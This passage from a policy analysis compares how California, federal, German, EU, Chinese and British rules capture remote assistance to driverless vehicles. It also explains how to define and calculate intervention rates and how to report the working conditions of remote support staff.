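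Companies submit new versions of these descriptions when they apply for a permit, ask for certain changes to one, or receive a request from the DMV, not on a regular schedule. The DMV dropped a proposal that would have required companies to update the descriptions within ten business days of any material change.

The rules address working hours only for remote drivers of heavy trucks, who must comply with the federal or state limits on truckers' hours. Their logs must be available for inspection at the company's terminal, but the company does not send them to the DMV. Remote assistants have no such limits, whether they support trucks or cars. Aurora says its agents cannot steer or brake, in which case the limits would not apply to them.

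### Emergency calls and follow-up questions

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) created separate duties for dealing with emergency officials. The DMV's regulations apply these duties only to vehicles weighing less than 10,001 pounds, so heavy trucks are exempt.

Companies must run a telephone line for officials whenever a vehicle is on a public road, and staff must answer within 30 seconds. Staff must know the vehicle's situation and be able to immobilize it, let an official move it, or have it move as the official directs. An official standing next to the vehicle must be able to reach staff just as quickly through a voice device. When officials close off an area, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. A company whose vehicles break this rule may have its permit restricted or suspended, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous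 Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

Companies do not have to report regularly on any of this. A company certifies in its permit application that it has enough staff to answer calls in time, but it does not have to send the DMV its actual answering times. If a fire captain waits four minutes, the DMV will probably learn of it only if somebody complains. A log of when each call was made and answered would be easy to produce, because a telephone system can record both times automatically.

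The DMV has broad powers to seek information after an incident. It can issue a preliminary information notice or a fuller request for information, and the company must provide what the DMV asks for. This may include video, software versions and all the factors that contributed to the incident, such as an agent's wrong answer.

If the Austin school-bus event had happened in Sacramento, neither a crash report nor an immobilization report would have been due, because the car did not crash or get stuck. A police officer who saw the car pass the bus could have issued a notice of noncompliance. The notice must at least identify the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the licence plate, and confirm that the automated driving system was on. The form also covers whether the vehicle had a human driver. But the officer could not have seen that an agent had answered the car's question, so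 the DMV would have had to ask whether one was involved. If no officer had been there and nobody had complained, nothing in the regular reports would have prompted the DMV to ask.

The rules for commercial service do not require the DMV to publish the reports. People can request them under the California Public Records Act, but the act exempts trade secrets and other confidential business information, so it is unclear how much the public can see.

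### The Public Utilities Commission

The Public Utilities Commission separately requires robotaxi permit holders to file quarterly data on their trips, including pick-ups, drop-offs, miles and waiting times. It posts versions of these files online.

The CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* expanded the requirements in November 2024, changing the level of detail for incidents and "stoppage events" and the rules for pilot programmes and collisions. According to Highways News' *California strengthens driverless reporting detail requirements*, companies must now provide incident data for individual trips, covering citations and stoppages as well as collisions. Linking a stoppage to a trip can show whether passengers were affected, which the DMV's immobilization form does not cover.

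California thus has two agencies collecting data on stuck vehicles, the commission under the name "stoppages" and the DMV under the name "immobilizations." Researchers should not add the two totals together or treat a difference between them as evidence that a company has hidden something. It would be simpler for drafters of a new duty to use one of the existing definitions and add fields to it.

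The commission's *Track 1A Decision*, a proposal from September 2026, quotes a statute that lets commission employees inspect "any books, accounts, records, memoranda, documents, papers, and correspondence" of a carrier. The commission may extend this to a carrier's affiliates. So it could probably examine a robotaxi company's staffing rosters today, although an independent contractor that employs the agents might argue that it is not an affiliate. An inspection would cover only one company at one time, and the public would not get the information.

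CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026) is a proposal in a rulemaking that the commission opened in August 2025. It covers exemptions, suspended permits, changes to where and when vehicles operate, airports, and reporting for vehicles built without human controls, but not remote staffing. It has no legal effect unless the commissioners vote for it, which they could do on October 8 at the earliest. The wider proceeding also covers partnerships between driverless-vehicle companies and other carriers (CPUC, 2025), so it is a natural place to decide who should report on agents when one company supplies the software and another takes the bookings.

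### Federal crash reports

The main federal reporting requirement is NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01, which requires named manufacturers and operators to report crashes nationwide. The order covers crashes in which the automated driving system was in use at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. Under the June 2025 version, companies have five days to report serious crashes, such as those in which someone dies, goes to hospital or is struck while walking or cycling. They must report less serious crashes monthly if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. The reports include the time, place, vehicle, road conditions, injuries and a written account. NHTSA publishes the data with some redactions.

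Companies state on the form what type of operator the vehicle had, and a remote operator is one of the options. This should identify a crash during remote driving, but it doesn't reliably identify remote assistance, because a company that regards its agents as advisers can reasonably answer that the vehicle had no operator. The written account may mention an agent, but the form has no separate field for whether one was connected, what the agent advised or whether the vehicle followed the advice.

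Adding those three fields would be one of the smaller reforms available and would take little extra work, because companies already have to investigate and describe each crash. The new fields would still miss errors that do not end in a crash. They would also not show how many assistance sessions succeed, which is needed to judge whether crashes during assistance are unusually common.

The California DMV requires companies to submit the full content of each federal report for crashes in the state. If NHTSA rescinds the order, companies must keep reporting to the DMV under the June 2025 rules. According to Highways News, the Public Utilities Commission's 2024 decision required companies to report any collision to the commission and NHTSA within one day, a shorter deadline than NHTSA's present one.

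### Rules abroad

Germany's Road Traffic Act comes closest to requiring a record of interventions. Since 2021 it has required each driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve its proposed manoeuvres. An implementing ordinance of 2022 sets technical qualifications for the role. Neither the Act nor the ordinance sets the number of vehicles one supervisor may support.

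Section 1g of the act lists the data that a vehicle's keeper must store, including how often and when a supervisor approved an alternative manoeuvre, the commands and information sent to the vehicle from outside, and network conditions such as latency. The keeper must store the data when a supervisor intervenes, and also after crashes, near-crashes, unplanned swerves and disruptions to operation. An answer like the one in Austin would count as information sent from outside, so the act avoids the argument over the word "control" that would have weakened California's March bill.

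In Germany, operators must store the data and hand them over when the Federal Motor Transport Authority asks. The rules don't require monthly totals or a public table. The authority may make non-identifying data available for research. Remote driving comes under a separate ordinance, which started a five-year trial in December 2025 and treats the person at the remote controls as the driver.

The European Union's rules deal more with approving vehicle types than with running fleets. Under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, manufacturers of fully automated vehicles must report safety-critical occurrences to the approval authorities within a month, and report on the vehicles' performance every year. Reportable occurrences include some failure-related interactions with remote staff, but would not include a routine question to an agent. Manufacturers might not employ the agents themselves, in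 which case they would have to get the information from whoever does.

Britain has created the legal powers for a reporting system but has not yet decided what the system will require. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, licensed operators will be responsible for detecting and dealing with problems on journeys when nobody in the vehicle is in charge. Ministers can make regulations on what information companies must collect and share, and giving certain false safety information is an offence. The act also requires the government to monitor how automated vehicles perform and publish an annual report.

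The Department for Transport began gathering evidence for the detailed rules, including those on operator licensing, in December 2025. It plans to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. Until then, companies can run passenger services under a separate permit. Permit holders must publish reports on the service, especially on how they protect passengers and meet the needs of older and disabled people. The act does not require these reports to cover interventions or staffing, but regulations or permit conditions could. A well-drafted proposal could become part of the original rules more easily in Britain than in any of the other places discussed.

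China set a minimum ratio of remote staff to vehicles, an approach that California abandoned. The Chinese Ministry of Transport's trial guidelines, issued in December 2023, allow fully driverless taxis to operate with remote safety staff if the city government agrees, with at least one staff member for every three vehicles. California's March bill had the same ratio. An authority needs to know how many people are on duty to enforce the ratio, but a minimum does not by itself make that number public, and a company that meets it has no reason to disclose how far it exceeds it.

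The Chinese guidelines also require vehicles to store data, including any remote commands received, from at least the last 90 seconds before a crash or a failure of the automated driving system. These data provide better evidence about a particular crash than NHTSA's form does. Like the German records, they do not provide an intervention rate, because nobody has to count the commands given during ordinary driving.

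### What the regimes capture

The table covers duties that apply now, together with the British framework. "Stored" means that the company keeps the data and an authority can obtain them, but the company does not report them regularly.

| Regime | Assistance requests | Remote driving | Recoveries | Staffing levels | Working hours | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Only whether the company tried remote assistance, or moved the vehicle by an assistant's command, during an immobilization | If it ended an immobilization | If the vehicle was stuck in a travel lane | Method for setting numbers only | Stored, for remote drivers of heavy trucks | On request, with exemptions |
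| California Public Utilities Commission | No general count | No general count | Partly, through stoppage events | No regular report; power to inspect records | No regular report; power to inspect records | Quarterly trip data, with redactions |
| NHTSA crash order | No | Type of operator, if there was a crash | No | No | No | Yes, with redactions |
| Germany | Approvals and outside messages stored | Separate trial rules | Disruptions stored | No fixed ratio | Not in the stored data | No; possible access for researchers |
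| European Union | Only if connected with a reportable occurrence | Only if connected with a reportable occurrence | No general count | No | No | Reports go to authorities |
| China | Remote commands stored before a crash or failure | Remote commands stored before a crash or failure | No general count | At least one person per three driverless taxis | No figure in the ratio rule | No public count |
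| Britain | Awaiting regulations | Awaiting regulations | Awaiting regulations | Awaiting regulations | Awaiting regulations | Annual government report on performance |

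## Defining and calculating an intervention rate

Regulators do not yet regularly collect figures on how often remote agents help vehicles that keep driving themselves. A drafter who wants such figures has to decide what operators should count and what they should divide the count by, and these choices can change the resulting rate by a factor of thousands.

### What to count

The question "How often do people intervene?" could refer to any of five counts. The table gives each count for a hypothetical robotaxi fleet that, in one month, completes 50,000 trips and drives 500,000 miles in 40,000 hours.

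| Count | What it includes | Events in the month | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance requests | Every call for help that a vehicle sends, answered or not | 100,000 | 200 |
| Answered requests | Requests after which an agent's input reaches the vehicle | 20,000 | 40 |
| Changes to the driving plan | Answers that make the vehicle do something other than what it had planned | 4,000 | 8 |
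| Remote driving | Episodes in which a person outside the vehicle steers, brakes or accelerates it | 50 | 0.1 |
| Field recoveries | Vehicles that someone drives or tows away | 25 | 0.05 |

The operator could truthfully say that its cars ask for help every five miles, or that somebody has to fetch one every 20,000 miles.

Requests and answers are the easiest counts to confuse. Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers, but gave no percentage. If two fleets each sent 100 requests, agents would answer 20 from a fleet whose cars resolved 80% themselves and five from a fleet whose cars resolved 95%.

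Markey asked what share of sessions led to a change in the driving plan, but this count leaves out approvals. A Motional car typically stops, proposes a plan and waits for permission to carry it out, and the agent may approve the plan unchanged. The Austin agent's factual "No" is also hard to classify. It is safer to record what kind of input the agent sent and how the vehicle responded.

Drafters should also avoid asking whether help was "necessary", a test that California's March bill applied to manual control. In a filing with the state's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) pointed out that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be sure in every case that the car needed an agent's help to proceed. This is a fair point, since a car waiting for an answer might have worked out how to proceed a few seconds later. The time and content of an agent's answer require no such judgement,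 and the companies already log both.

Some sessions begin because a rider, rather than the vehicle, needs help. Tesla's agents respond to both, according to Tesla's letter, but a rider's question about a locked door provides little information about how well the car drives. One difficult situation can also produce several events. A blocked car might send three requests, receive two answers and then need a tow truck. If the operator gives all of these the same event number, a regulator can count the situation once.

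### What to divide by

The same invented month gives four rates for answered requests, assuming that agents spend an average of 30 seconds on each.

| Rate | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per 1,000 miles | 1,000 × events ÷ miles | 40 |
| Per trip | events ÷ trips | 0.4 |
| Per vehicle-hour | events ÷ hours of driving | 0.5 |
| Share of driving time under human attention | total seconds of attention ÷ (3,600 × hours of driving) | 0.42% |

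A rate per mile works well for comparing similar services but can mislead when the services differ. Suppose agents help a city robotaxi three times per 1,000 miles and a motorway truck once per 1,000 miles. If the robotaxi averages 15 mph and the truck 60 mph, the robotaxi gets help 0.045 times an hour and the truck 0.06 times. The truck gets help less often per mile but more often per hour. Rates per trip have a similar weakness, because a longer trip gives a vehicle more chances to need help.

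Calculating a rate per vehicle-hour requires the actual hours driven, which companies seldom publish. During the San Francisco power cut of December 20, 2025, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Waymo logged 1,593 stops there of two minutes or more. If every car had been on the road for all 11 hours, the fleet would have driven for 9,119 vehicle-hours and averaged 0.17 stops per vehicle-hour. The true rate was higher, because many of the cars must have spent less time there.

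Only the share of driving time, among the four rates, distinguishes a ten-second question from a ten-minute rescue. Its value depends on when the clock starts. Interiano wrote that Aurora begins recording a session when an agent opens the remote assistance software. A company that started the clock when the vehicle sent its request would also count the wait for an agent. A duty should require both start times so that the regulator can separate the wait from the time an agent spent on the request.

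### Cruise's figures from 2023

In 2023, the New York Times reported that workers at Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, intervened remotely every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied on Hacker News that agents assisted the cars "2-4% of the time on average" in complex cities. He said the newspaper's figure referred to how often cars started a remote assistance session, as Teslarati reported, and that the cars resolved many of these before a person looked. A Cruise spokesperson later said that a session typically occurred every four to five miles, according to Gizmodo.

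Cruise's figures are compatible because one measures the distance between assistance sessions (four to five miles) and the other measures the share of time cars were being assisted (2–4%). If the cars averaged 12 mph, they would have covered that distance in 20 to 25 minutes, with 24 to 60 seconds of assistance per session. The Truth About Cars' *Shocker* reports that Cruise had one agent for every 15 to 20 vehicles. Assisting that many cars 2–4% of the time would keep an agent busy for 30% to 80% of a shift, which is plausible.

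Cruise did not publish how often an agent's input reached a car, which is the count most readers would have had in mind when they read that workers "intervened". Dividing the miles by sessions started overstated that frequency by an unknown amount, and the share of time did not give a number of events.

Vogt also wrote that reducing assistance much further would save little money, and that having people review some situations was useful. Cruise's rate therefore reflected both how much help the company chose to use and what its cars could do alone.

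### What Waymo's staffing figures allow

Waymo has not published an intervention rate, but its staffing sets an upper limit on one measured in agent time. In February 2026 it had about 70 agents on duty at any time, and each week its cars drove more than 4 million miles and made over 400,000 trips. Seventy agents supply 42.3 million seconds of work a week (70 × 604,800), which is at most 10.6 agent-seconds per mile, or 106 per trip.

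If the cars averaged 15 mph, each mile would take 240 seconds, and agents could be attending to the cars for at most 4.4% of the cars' driving time. Given these staffing figures, people cannot be driving Waymo's cars remotely all the time.

The website Human Progress goes further, arguing in a commentary that the same figures show the system handling the vast majority of situations "without requesting human input". The figures do not show this, because requests that the cars resolve before an agent looks at them take no agent time, so the figures are consistent with any number of such requests.

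The figures do not reveal the number of handled requests either. If agents are busy half the time and spend 30 seconds on each request, they handle one for every 5.7 miles. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Time agents are busy | Seconds per request | Miles per handled request | Handled requests per 1,000 miles | Handled requests per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 1.2 | 847 | 8.5 |
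| 50% | 30 | 5.7 | 176 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 60 | 28 | 35 | 0.35 |
| 10% | 120 | 113 | 9 | 0.09 |

The highest rate is almost 100 times the lowest, and all four are consistent with 70 agents. Waymo's letter contains hints of both a high rate and a low one. According to the letter, exchanges last only seconds, which would allow agents to handle many of them. But the letter also says that the average wait for advice, including the agent's reading time, is only seconds. Agents could hardly answer that fast unless they were often free, which would mean fewer requests.

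Some of the agents' work, such as cleanliness checks, has little to do with driving and should not count against the driving system. The 70 also include the Event Response Team, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). For any given workload, help with driving must therefore be rarer than the table suggests, but Waymo has not said by how much.

A regulator would need the number of requests agents handled, sorted by purpose, to turn the staffing figure into a rate. If it also had the average handling time, it could check that number against the hours agents worked.

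### Percentages without totals

Motional told Markey that help with unusual static obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026, which looks like evidence of falling intervention rates. In its letter, Motional attributes the drop to better lane changes and other avoidance skills.

A share does not show how often something happens, because it also depends on everything else in the total. Suppose Motional's agents had 1,000 interactions over some distance in 2022, 900 about static obstacles and 100 about other problems, and the static-obstacle share later fell to 6% over the same distance. If interactions about other problems stayed at 100, those about static obstacles would have fallen to about six, and the total by 89%. If the total stayed at 1,000, interactions about static obstacles would have fallen to 60, but those about other problems would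 have risen to 940. If the total grew to 15,000, 900 interactions would still be about static obstacles, so there would have been no improvement on them.

A fifteenfold rise is unlikely, and Motional's explanation for the fall is reasonable. But its percentages cannot show whether its cars need less help overall. Motional would have to give the number of interactions and the miles driven in both periods to show that.

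### Rare events

If the events are independent, the hypothetical fleet's 20,000 answered requests are enough to estimate their rate to within about 1.4%. Remote driving and field recoveries may be so rare that chance affects their measured rates far more.

A report of zero events is the simplest case. If events happen independently at a true rate of r per mile, the probability of seeing none in M miles is e^(−rM), which falls to 5% when rM is about 3. An operator with no events in M miles can therefore say with 95% confidence that its true rate is below about 3/M.

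Nuro reported over 1.7 million autonomous miles on public roads without an at-fault incident. By this formula, its true rate could still be as high as one incident per 570,000 miles. Motional reported that remote assistance had never caused or contributed to a crash or near-miss, but its letter does not give the mileage, so a regulator cannot calculate an upper limit for Motional's rate.

Small counts also make trends hard to read. Suppose an operator has four field recoveries in one month and eight in the next, over the same mileage. Even if the underlying rate had not changed, 12 recoveries would split at least that unevenly between the two months about 39% of the time. A regulator should publish the counts and an uncertainty range with the rates, and combine several months before drawing conclusions about recoveries.

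These calculations assume that events occur independently of one another. That assumption failed during the San Francisco power cut, when many cars encountered dark traffic signals at the same time. Regulators should show days like that separately, because including them in the average would make an ordinary month look much worse, while omitting them would hide the kind of failure that cities complain about most.

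### A better operator with a worse average

Even with exact counts, a ranking of operators can be wrong if they drive in different places. In this invented example, one city has wide, quiet streets and the other has a crowded centre. Each cell gives the interventions, the miles driven and the rate per 1,000 miles.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet city | 100 in 100,000 miles: 1.0 | 1,350 in 900,000 miles: 1.5 |
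| Crowded city | 4,500 in 900,000 miles: 5.0 | 600 in 100,000 miles: 6.0 |
| Both cities | 4,600 in 1,000,000 miles: 4.6 | 1,950 in 1,000,000 miles: 1.95 |

Operator A has the lower rate in each city, but its overall rate is more than twice as high as B's because it drives most of its miles in the city where driving is harder. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. One remedy is to apply each operator's local rates to the same split of miles between the cities. If half the miles were in each city, A would have 3.0 interventions per 1,000 miles and B would have 3.75.

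This adjustment is another reason to collect both mileage and interventions by place, and ideally by type of road. Waymo wrote that it already sorts its request figures by city and time of day to plan staffing, so it would not have to start collecting them for a regulator.

### What went wrong with disengagement reports

California's disengagement reports failed partly because of how the state defined a disengagement. Under the DMV's 2018 regulations, companies testing autonomous vehicles had to report each year how many miles they had driven in autonomous mode, how often that mode had disengaged and why. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the old definition of a disengagement as a deactivation of autonomous mode because the technology had failed, or because safe operation required the test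 driver to take immediate control. For driverless vehicles, it was a deactivation required for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public.

To apply the definition, someone had to judge what safety required. When the California DMV abolished the reports, it described them as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions", which is much broader than the definition. A company that followed this description would have reported far more events than one that followed the definition closely.

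Suppose two companies each test their vehicles for 10,000 miles, and each company's test drivers take over 100 times. One company reports every takeover, a rate of 10 per 1,000 miles. The other replays each event in simulation and reports only the five in which its vehicle would have hit something or broken a traffic law, a rate of 0.5 per 1,000 miles. The second company's technology would appear 20 times better, even though the driving was the same.

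The reports also left out most of what the public would have wanted to know about robotaxis. They covered only vehicles operating under test permits, which drove about 9 million miles in the year to November 2025. Waymo's commercial service did not have to file them. The reports did not include advice from remote agents either.

Companies had an interest in ending the reports, but their objection about routine takeovers was sound. A company's disengagement count could also be misleadingly low if its drivers did not take over when they should have.

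The DMV could have asked for more detail in the reports instead of replacing them in 2026. AB 3061, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required each report to state whether the vehicle's technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger initiated the disengagement, according to LegiScan. The DMV could then have separated the system's own shutdowns from drivers' decisions to intervene, but it still couldn't have told which of those decisions were necessary.

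The DMV's new rule on hard braking is a better model for defining an intervention because nobody has to decide whether the braking was justified. On roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, companies testing vehicles must report any braking that cuts speed by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) and exceeds a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. A drafter could define an intervention in the same way, for example, as any answer that reaches a vehicle after it has stood in a travel lane for ten seconds.

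### Do unstandardized rates mislead?

Vehicles that get stuck provide a good test of May Mobility's objection that unstandardized figures could mislead, since California has several definitions for them.

Waymo explains that the Public Utilities Commission's "stoppage events" are those in which a vehicle stops for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help, which can come from a remote agent. According to LegiPlex, AB 3061 would have let the DMV set its own minimum, up to 180 seconds. The DMV's current rules set no minimum time, but an event counts only if a person has to retrieve or drive the vehicle.

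These definitions give very different totals for the San Francisco power cut. Waymo counted 1,593 stoppage events. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, so at most 63 ended with manual retrieval. Some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic, so the number of immobilizations under the DMV's present definition would be even lower. A newspaper that compared one company's stoppages with another's immobilizations could make the first company look at least 25 times worse, even if both companies' cars had performed identically.

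Other counts from that day are even smaller. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, according to the California State Assembly, and Waymo knew of two cars that emergency staff had moved themselves. Each count is a reasonable measure, but they measure different things and are not interchangeable.

Waymo warned that, even with the 120-second limit, its total of 1,593 stops might include cars waiting in ordinary traffic or behind another stationary vehicle. A car in a queue does not need help, so if any were counted, either the definition was too broad or Waymo applied it too broadly.

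May Mobility is therefore right that unstandardized rates can mislead, but that is a reason to standardize them. Companies are unlikely to agree on a standard while each keeps its figures secret. The DMV has already set one for immobilizations and braking by giving companies templates with a data dictionary, which specifies the content, format and units of each field. It could do the same for remote assistance.

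The objection is also weaker for trends within one company. If May Mobility counts sessions the same way every month, readers can see whether its vehicles need less help over time, without a comparison to Waymo's. The company would have to disclose any change in its method and recalculate earlier months where it could. May Mobility also argued that its rate keeps changing because its technology is improving quickly. Rapid change makes old figures a poor guide to current performance, which is a reason to report often.

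Even with a standard, request rates would be a poor basis for ranking companies. Waymo's cars sometimes request help when they could confidently proceed without it, while another company's might do so only when they are stuck. The two companies' rates would differ even if both counted perfectly and drove the same streets. A low rate might also mean that an operator had set its vehicles to avoid requesting help. Remote driving, field recoveries and time spent blocking a lane while waiting for an agent are fairer comparisons because they affect other people on the road more directly.

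### A model set of fields

The California Public Utilities Commission's *CPED Staff Proposal* already contains some of what a duty would need. For stoppages that agents resolve, it includes fields for when the remote operator connected, when the vehicle returned to automated operation, how many passengers were on board and how their ride ended. The commission adopted a modified version of the proposal in 2024, and a drafter could extend these fields to all remote assistance.

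The set below would allow a regulator to calculate every rate discussed above.

| Field | What the operator records |
|---|---|
| Event number | One number for all requests, answers and recoveries that arise from the same situation |
| Who started it | Vehicle, rider, agent or emergency official |
| Times | When the vehicle sent its request, an agent connected, the input reached the vehicle, the agent finished and the vehicle moved on |
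| Reason | An entry from a fixed list, such as blocked lane, traffic signal, school bus, emergency scene or cabin check |
| Human input | None, fact, approval, suggested path, command to move or stop, remote driving or field recovery |
| Vehicle's response | Followed, adjusted, delayed or rejected the input, or resolved the question before it arrived |
| Position while waiting | Moving, stopped in a travel lane or stopped elsewhere |
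| Result | Vehicle drove on, someone recovered it, it crashed, or police alleged a violation |
| Conditions | City, road type and software version |
| Driving totals | Driverless miles, trips and vehicle-hours for each city and road type |
| Accuracy | Number of answers the operator checked and number it found to be wrong |

For routine assistance, monthly totals for each combination of reason, input and response would be enough. Operators could send individual records only for remote driving, field recoveries and any answer followed by a crash or an alleged violation. If Waymo's agents were busy half the time and each request took 30 seconds, they would handle about 700,000 requests a week, and the DMV could not read a separate record for each.

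The accuracy field covers mistakes that nobody outside the company notices. In the Austin case, a record would show that the car requested help with a school bus, received information and acted on it, but only a check of the answer would show that the agent was wrong. Waymo, Tesla and May Mobility already review samples of their agents' work. Sample size matters because an operator that checked 1,000 randomly chosen answers and found no mistakes could still have a true error rate of 0.3%, or about 2,100 wrong answers a week if its agents gave 700,000.

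## Reporting the working conditions of support staff

An error rate measures how often agents give wrong answers. To look for causes, a regulator also needs records of working conditions, which can show whether the agents were rushed, new to the job or eleven hours into a shift. Unions and agents also have uses for these records, even when there has been no crash. California dropped the staffing records from SB 1246, so the seven letters to Markey remain the main public source of this information.

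### Hours, training and mistakes

Markey asked how many hours agents work per shift and how companies manage fatigue, distraction and errors. The first table shows the companies' answers on hours. It also covers latency, and some companies supplied those figures in later correspondence with Markey's office.

| Company | Where agents work, and for whom | Shift | Breaks | One-way latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
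| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh; employees | 12 hours, day or night | Lunch and other breaks away from the desk | No figure |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan; employees | 7 hours 45 minutes | 10 minutes per 75 worked, plus 30 for lunch | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms |
| Motional | Las Vegas; employer not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States; employer not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 200 ms |
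| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto; employees | About 7.5 hours in the seat, at most five days in a row | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 for lunch | No figure |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines; vendors help oversee the Philippine agents | Typically nine hours | Agents can log out for a break | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | United States; employer not stated | Not stated | Regular breaks and lunch, no lengths given | Worst case 333 ms |

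The shift lengths reported by May Mobility and Tesla are not comparable because they treat breaks differently. May Mobility's agents typically work from 9:45 a.m. to 6 p.m., which is 8 hours 15 minutes, so the company's figure must leave out lunch. They spend 6 hours 55 minutes of that time actively working. Tesla's figure of 7.5 hours excludes all breaks, and the whole day is about 8.5 hours. A duty should require operators to report start times, end times and the number of minutes an agent was available to take requests.

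Aurora's 12-hour shifts are by far the longest. Its agents alternate between four days a week and three, Interiano wrote, so they average 42 hours a week. Whether 12 hours is too long depends partly on how busy the agents are, and the letter has no information about that. Agents have to fight boredom if they answer two requests in a night, and have little time to recover between requests if they answer two hundred.

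The companies also described how they train agents and what happens when an agent makes a mistake or gets tired.

| Company | Training and licence | Measures of performance | After a mistake | When an agent is tired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Courses, shadowing and practice; US licence and five years' driving | Efficiency and performance | Investigates the cause; may change tools or procedures | Fatigue reports and time off, without retaliation |
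| May Mobility | Multi-day course, simulation and supervised sessions; US licence | Session data and live observation | Simulation and counselling; dismissal if errors persist or are severe | Leaves active duty, without discipline |
| Motional | About 60 days; US licence, with a few exceptions | Completed sessions; time to connect and resolve | Not stated | Not stated |
| Nuro | Structured programme; US licence | Continuing monitoring | Not stated | Fatigue programme, few details |
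| Tesla | Classroom and in-car training; US licence held for three years | Random audits of help requests | Comes off duty for coaching | Need not continue, but drowsiness may lead to dismissal |
| Waymo | Certification for each type of request, renewed every six months; local licence | Correctness and handling time | Loses certification at once, until retrained | Logs out, and software reassigns the work |
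| Zoox | Training to California's rules; driver's licence | Tests, audits and live supervision | Immediate feedback where appropriate | Regular breaks |

Waymo's immediate decertification prevents an agent who has just made a serious error from assisting another car, but it may also discourage agents from admitting errors that nobody else has noticed. That effect depends largely on whether agents lose pay while they retrain, which Waymo does not say in its letter. A regulator could ask for the number of decertifications, but would also need the number of answers the company checked, because a company that audits more answers could appear to have a worse workforce.

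Tesla's fatigue policy lets agents stop working if they report feeling tired, but an agent whom a supervisor finds drowsy may lose their job. Tired agents therefore have to judge whether speaking up will be treated as a fatigue report or as evidence against them. The written right to stop matters less than how often agents use it and whether they are paid for the rest of the shift. A year without fatigue reports from a round-the-clock operation would be a reason to talk to the agents, since it would not show that they were all well rested.

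Handling time also needs to be interpreted carefully. A falling average might mean that Waymo's tools have improved, that its cars are sending easier questions, or that agents are reading the screen less carefully. The accuracy figures from the previous section would help to distinguish these explanations. It also matters whether Waymo only records handling time or penalises agents who miss a target. Waymo has not disclosed which it does.

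### Location and latency

Markey's office considers overseas assistance risky partly because signals take longer to arrive. Waymo replied that network routing matters more than physical distance, and that its two American sites, more than 1,000 miles apart, have the same latency. Distance within the United States evidently makes little difference, but Waymo's median latency from abroad is still two-thirds higher than its domestic median.

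The extra 100 milliseconds are short compared with the time an agent takes to answer. At 25 mph, a car travels about 1.1 metres during the extra delay, but 56 metres if the agent takes five seconds to answer. Many cars are stationary while they wait, so both distances matter less. For remote assistance, a regulator would learn more from the full waiting time and the number of dropped connections than from the median network delay. Network delay matters more for remote driving, because the driver has to react to a moving picture.

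Location also affects when agents work. When it is 9 a.m. in San Francisco in winter, it is 1 a.m. the next day in Manila. Waymo gave three examples of shifts, including 5 a.m. to 2 p.m., but no time zone, so the letter does not show how many of its Philippine agents work through the night. Operators should have to report hours in the agent's local time.

### Pay, turnover and contractors

Markey's questions covered hours and fatigue but not wages. Aurora volunteered that its agents are eligible for bonuses, shares and benefits. None of the companies gave an amount.

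General call-centre wages are only a rough guide to what Waymo's vendors pay their agents. Fortune (2026) put monthly pay in Philippine call centres at 15,000 to more than 120,000 pesos, or about $243 to $1,948, against an average of about $2,866 in the United States. If Waymo's vendors pay within that range, their agents could earn from a twelfth to two-thirds of the American average. Pay at the very bottom of the range seems unlikely, because Waymo requires agents to have good English and a clean driving record and to take a test of spatial recognition.

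How a company calculates pay may affect safety more than how much it pays. A bonus for short handling times gives an agent a reason to hurry. A duty could require the company to disclose base pay, paid breaks and any bonus tied to speed or accuracy. It could also require the company to compare pay with the local minimum wage, so that readers do not mistake differences in living costs for differences in treatment.

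The DMV has acknowledged that agents may change jobs often. An annual turnover rate would confirm this, but would not show whether experienced agents are on duty when needed. A better figure is the share of agent-hours worked by people who qualified within the previous six months. At Motional, where training takes about 60 days, an agent who left after a year would have spent roughly a sixth of that time in training.

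There is little first-hand reporting on conditions. *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026) presents an interview with an anonymous contractor who worked at Waymo's parking depots in San Francisco as evidence of poor labour practices. The Bay Area Current, which published it, is openly hostile to Waymo, and one worker cannot represent a workforce. But the interview raises a problem of scope for a reporting duty. *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026) describes support staff as updating, cleaning and recovering the cars. If the same contractor cleans a car at the depot in the morning and fetches a stranded one in the afternoon, a duty limited to "field staff" might cover only half the shift.

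Contracting also affects who holds the records. Waymo supervises its Philippine agents together with vendors, so the vendors may hold the rosters and payroll records that an inspector would need to check the figures. A duty should make the operator responsible for reporting on everyone who supports its vehicles, whoever signs their contracts, and require separate figures for employees and contractors.

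### What experiments say about workload

Experiments on remote staff provide better evidence about short busy periods than about long working days. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) had 23 people with no experience of remote control guide simulated cars through motorway road works. Between one and four cars requested help at the same time, and each participant had two minutes to get them all through. Participants' average workload rating, on a 20-point scale, rose from 5.50 with one car to 9.54 with four. They also missed more requests and left cars waiting longer.

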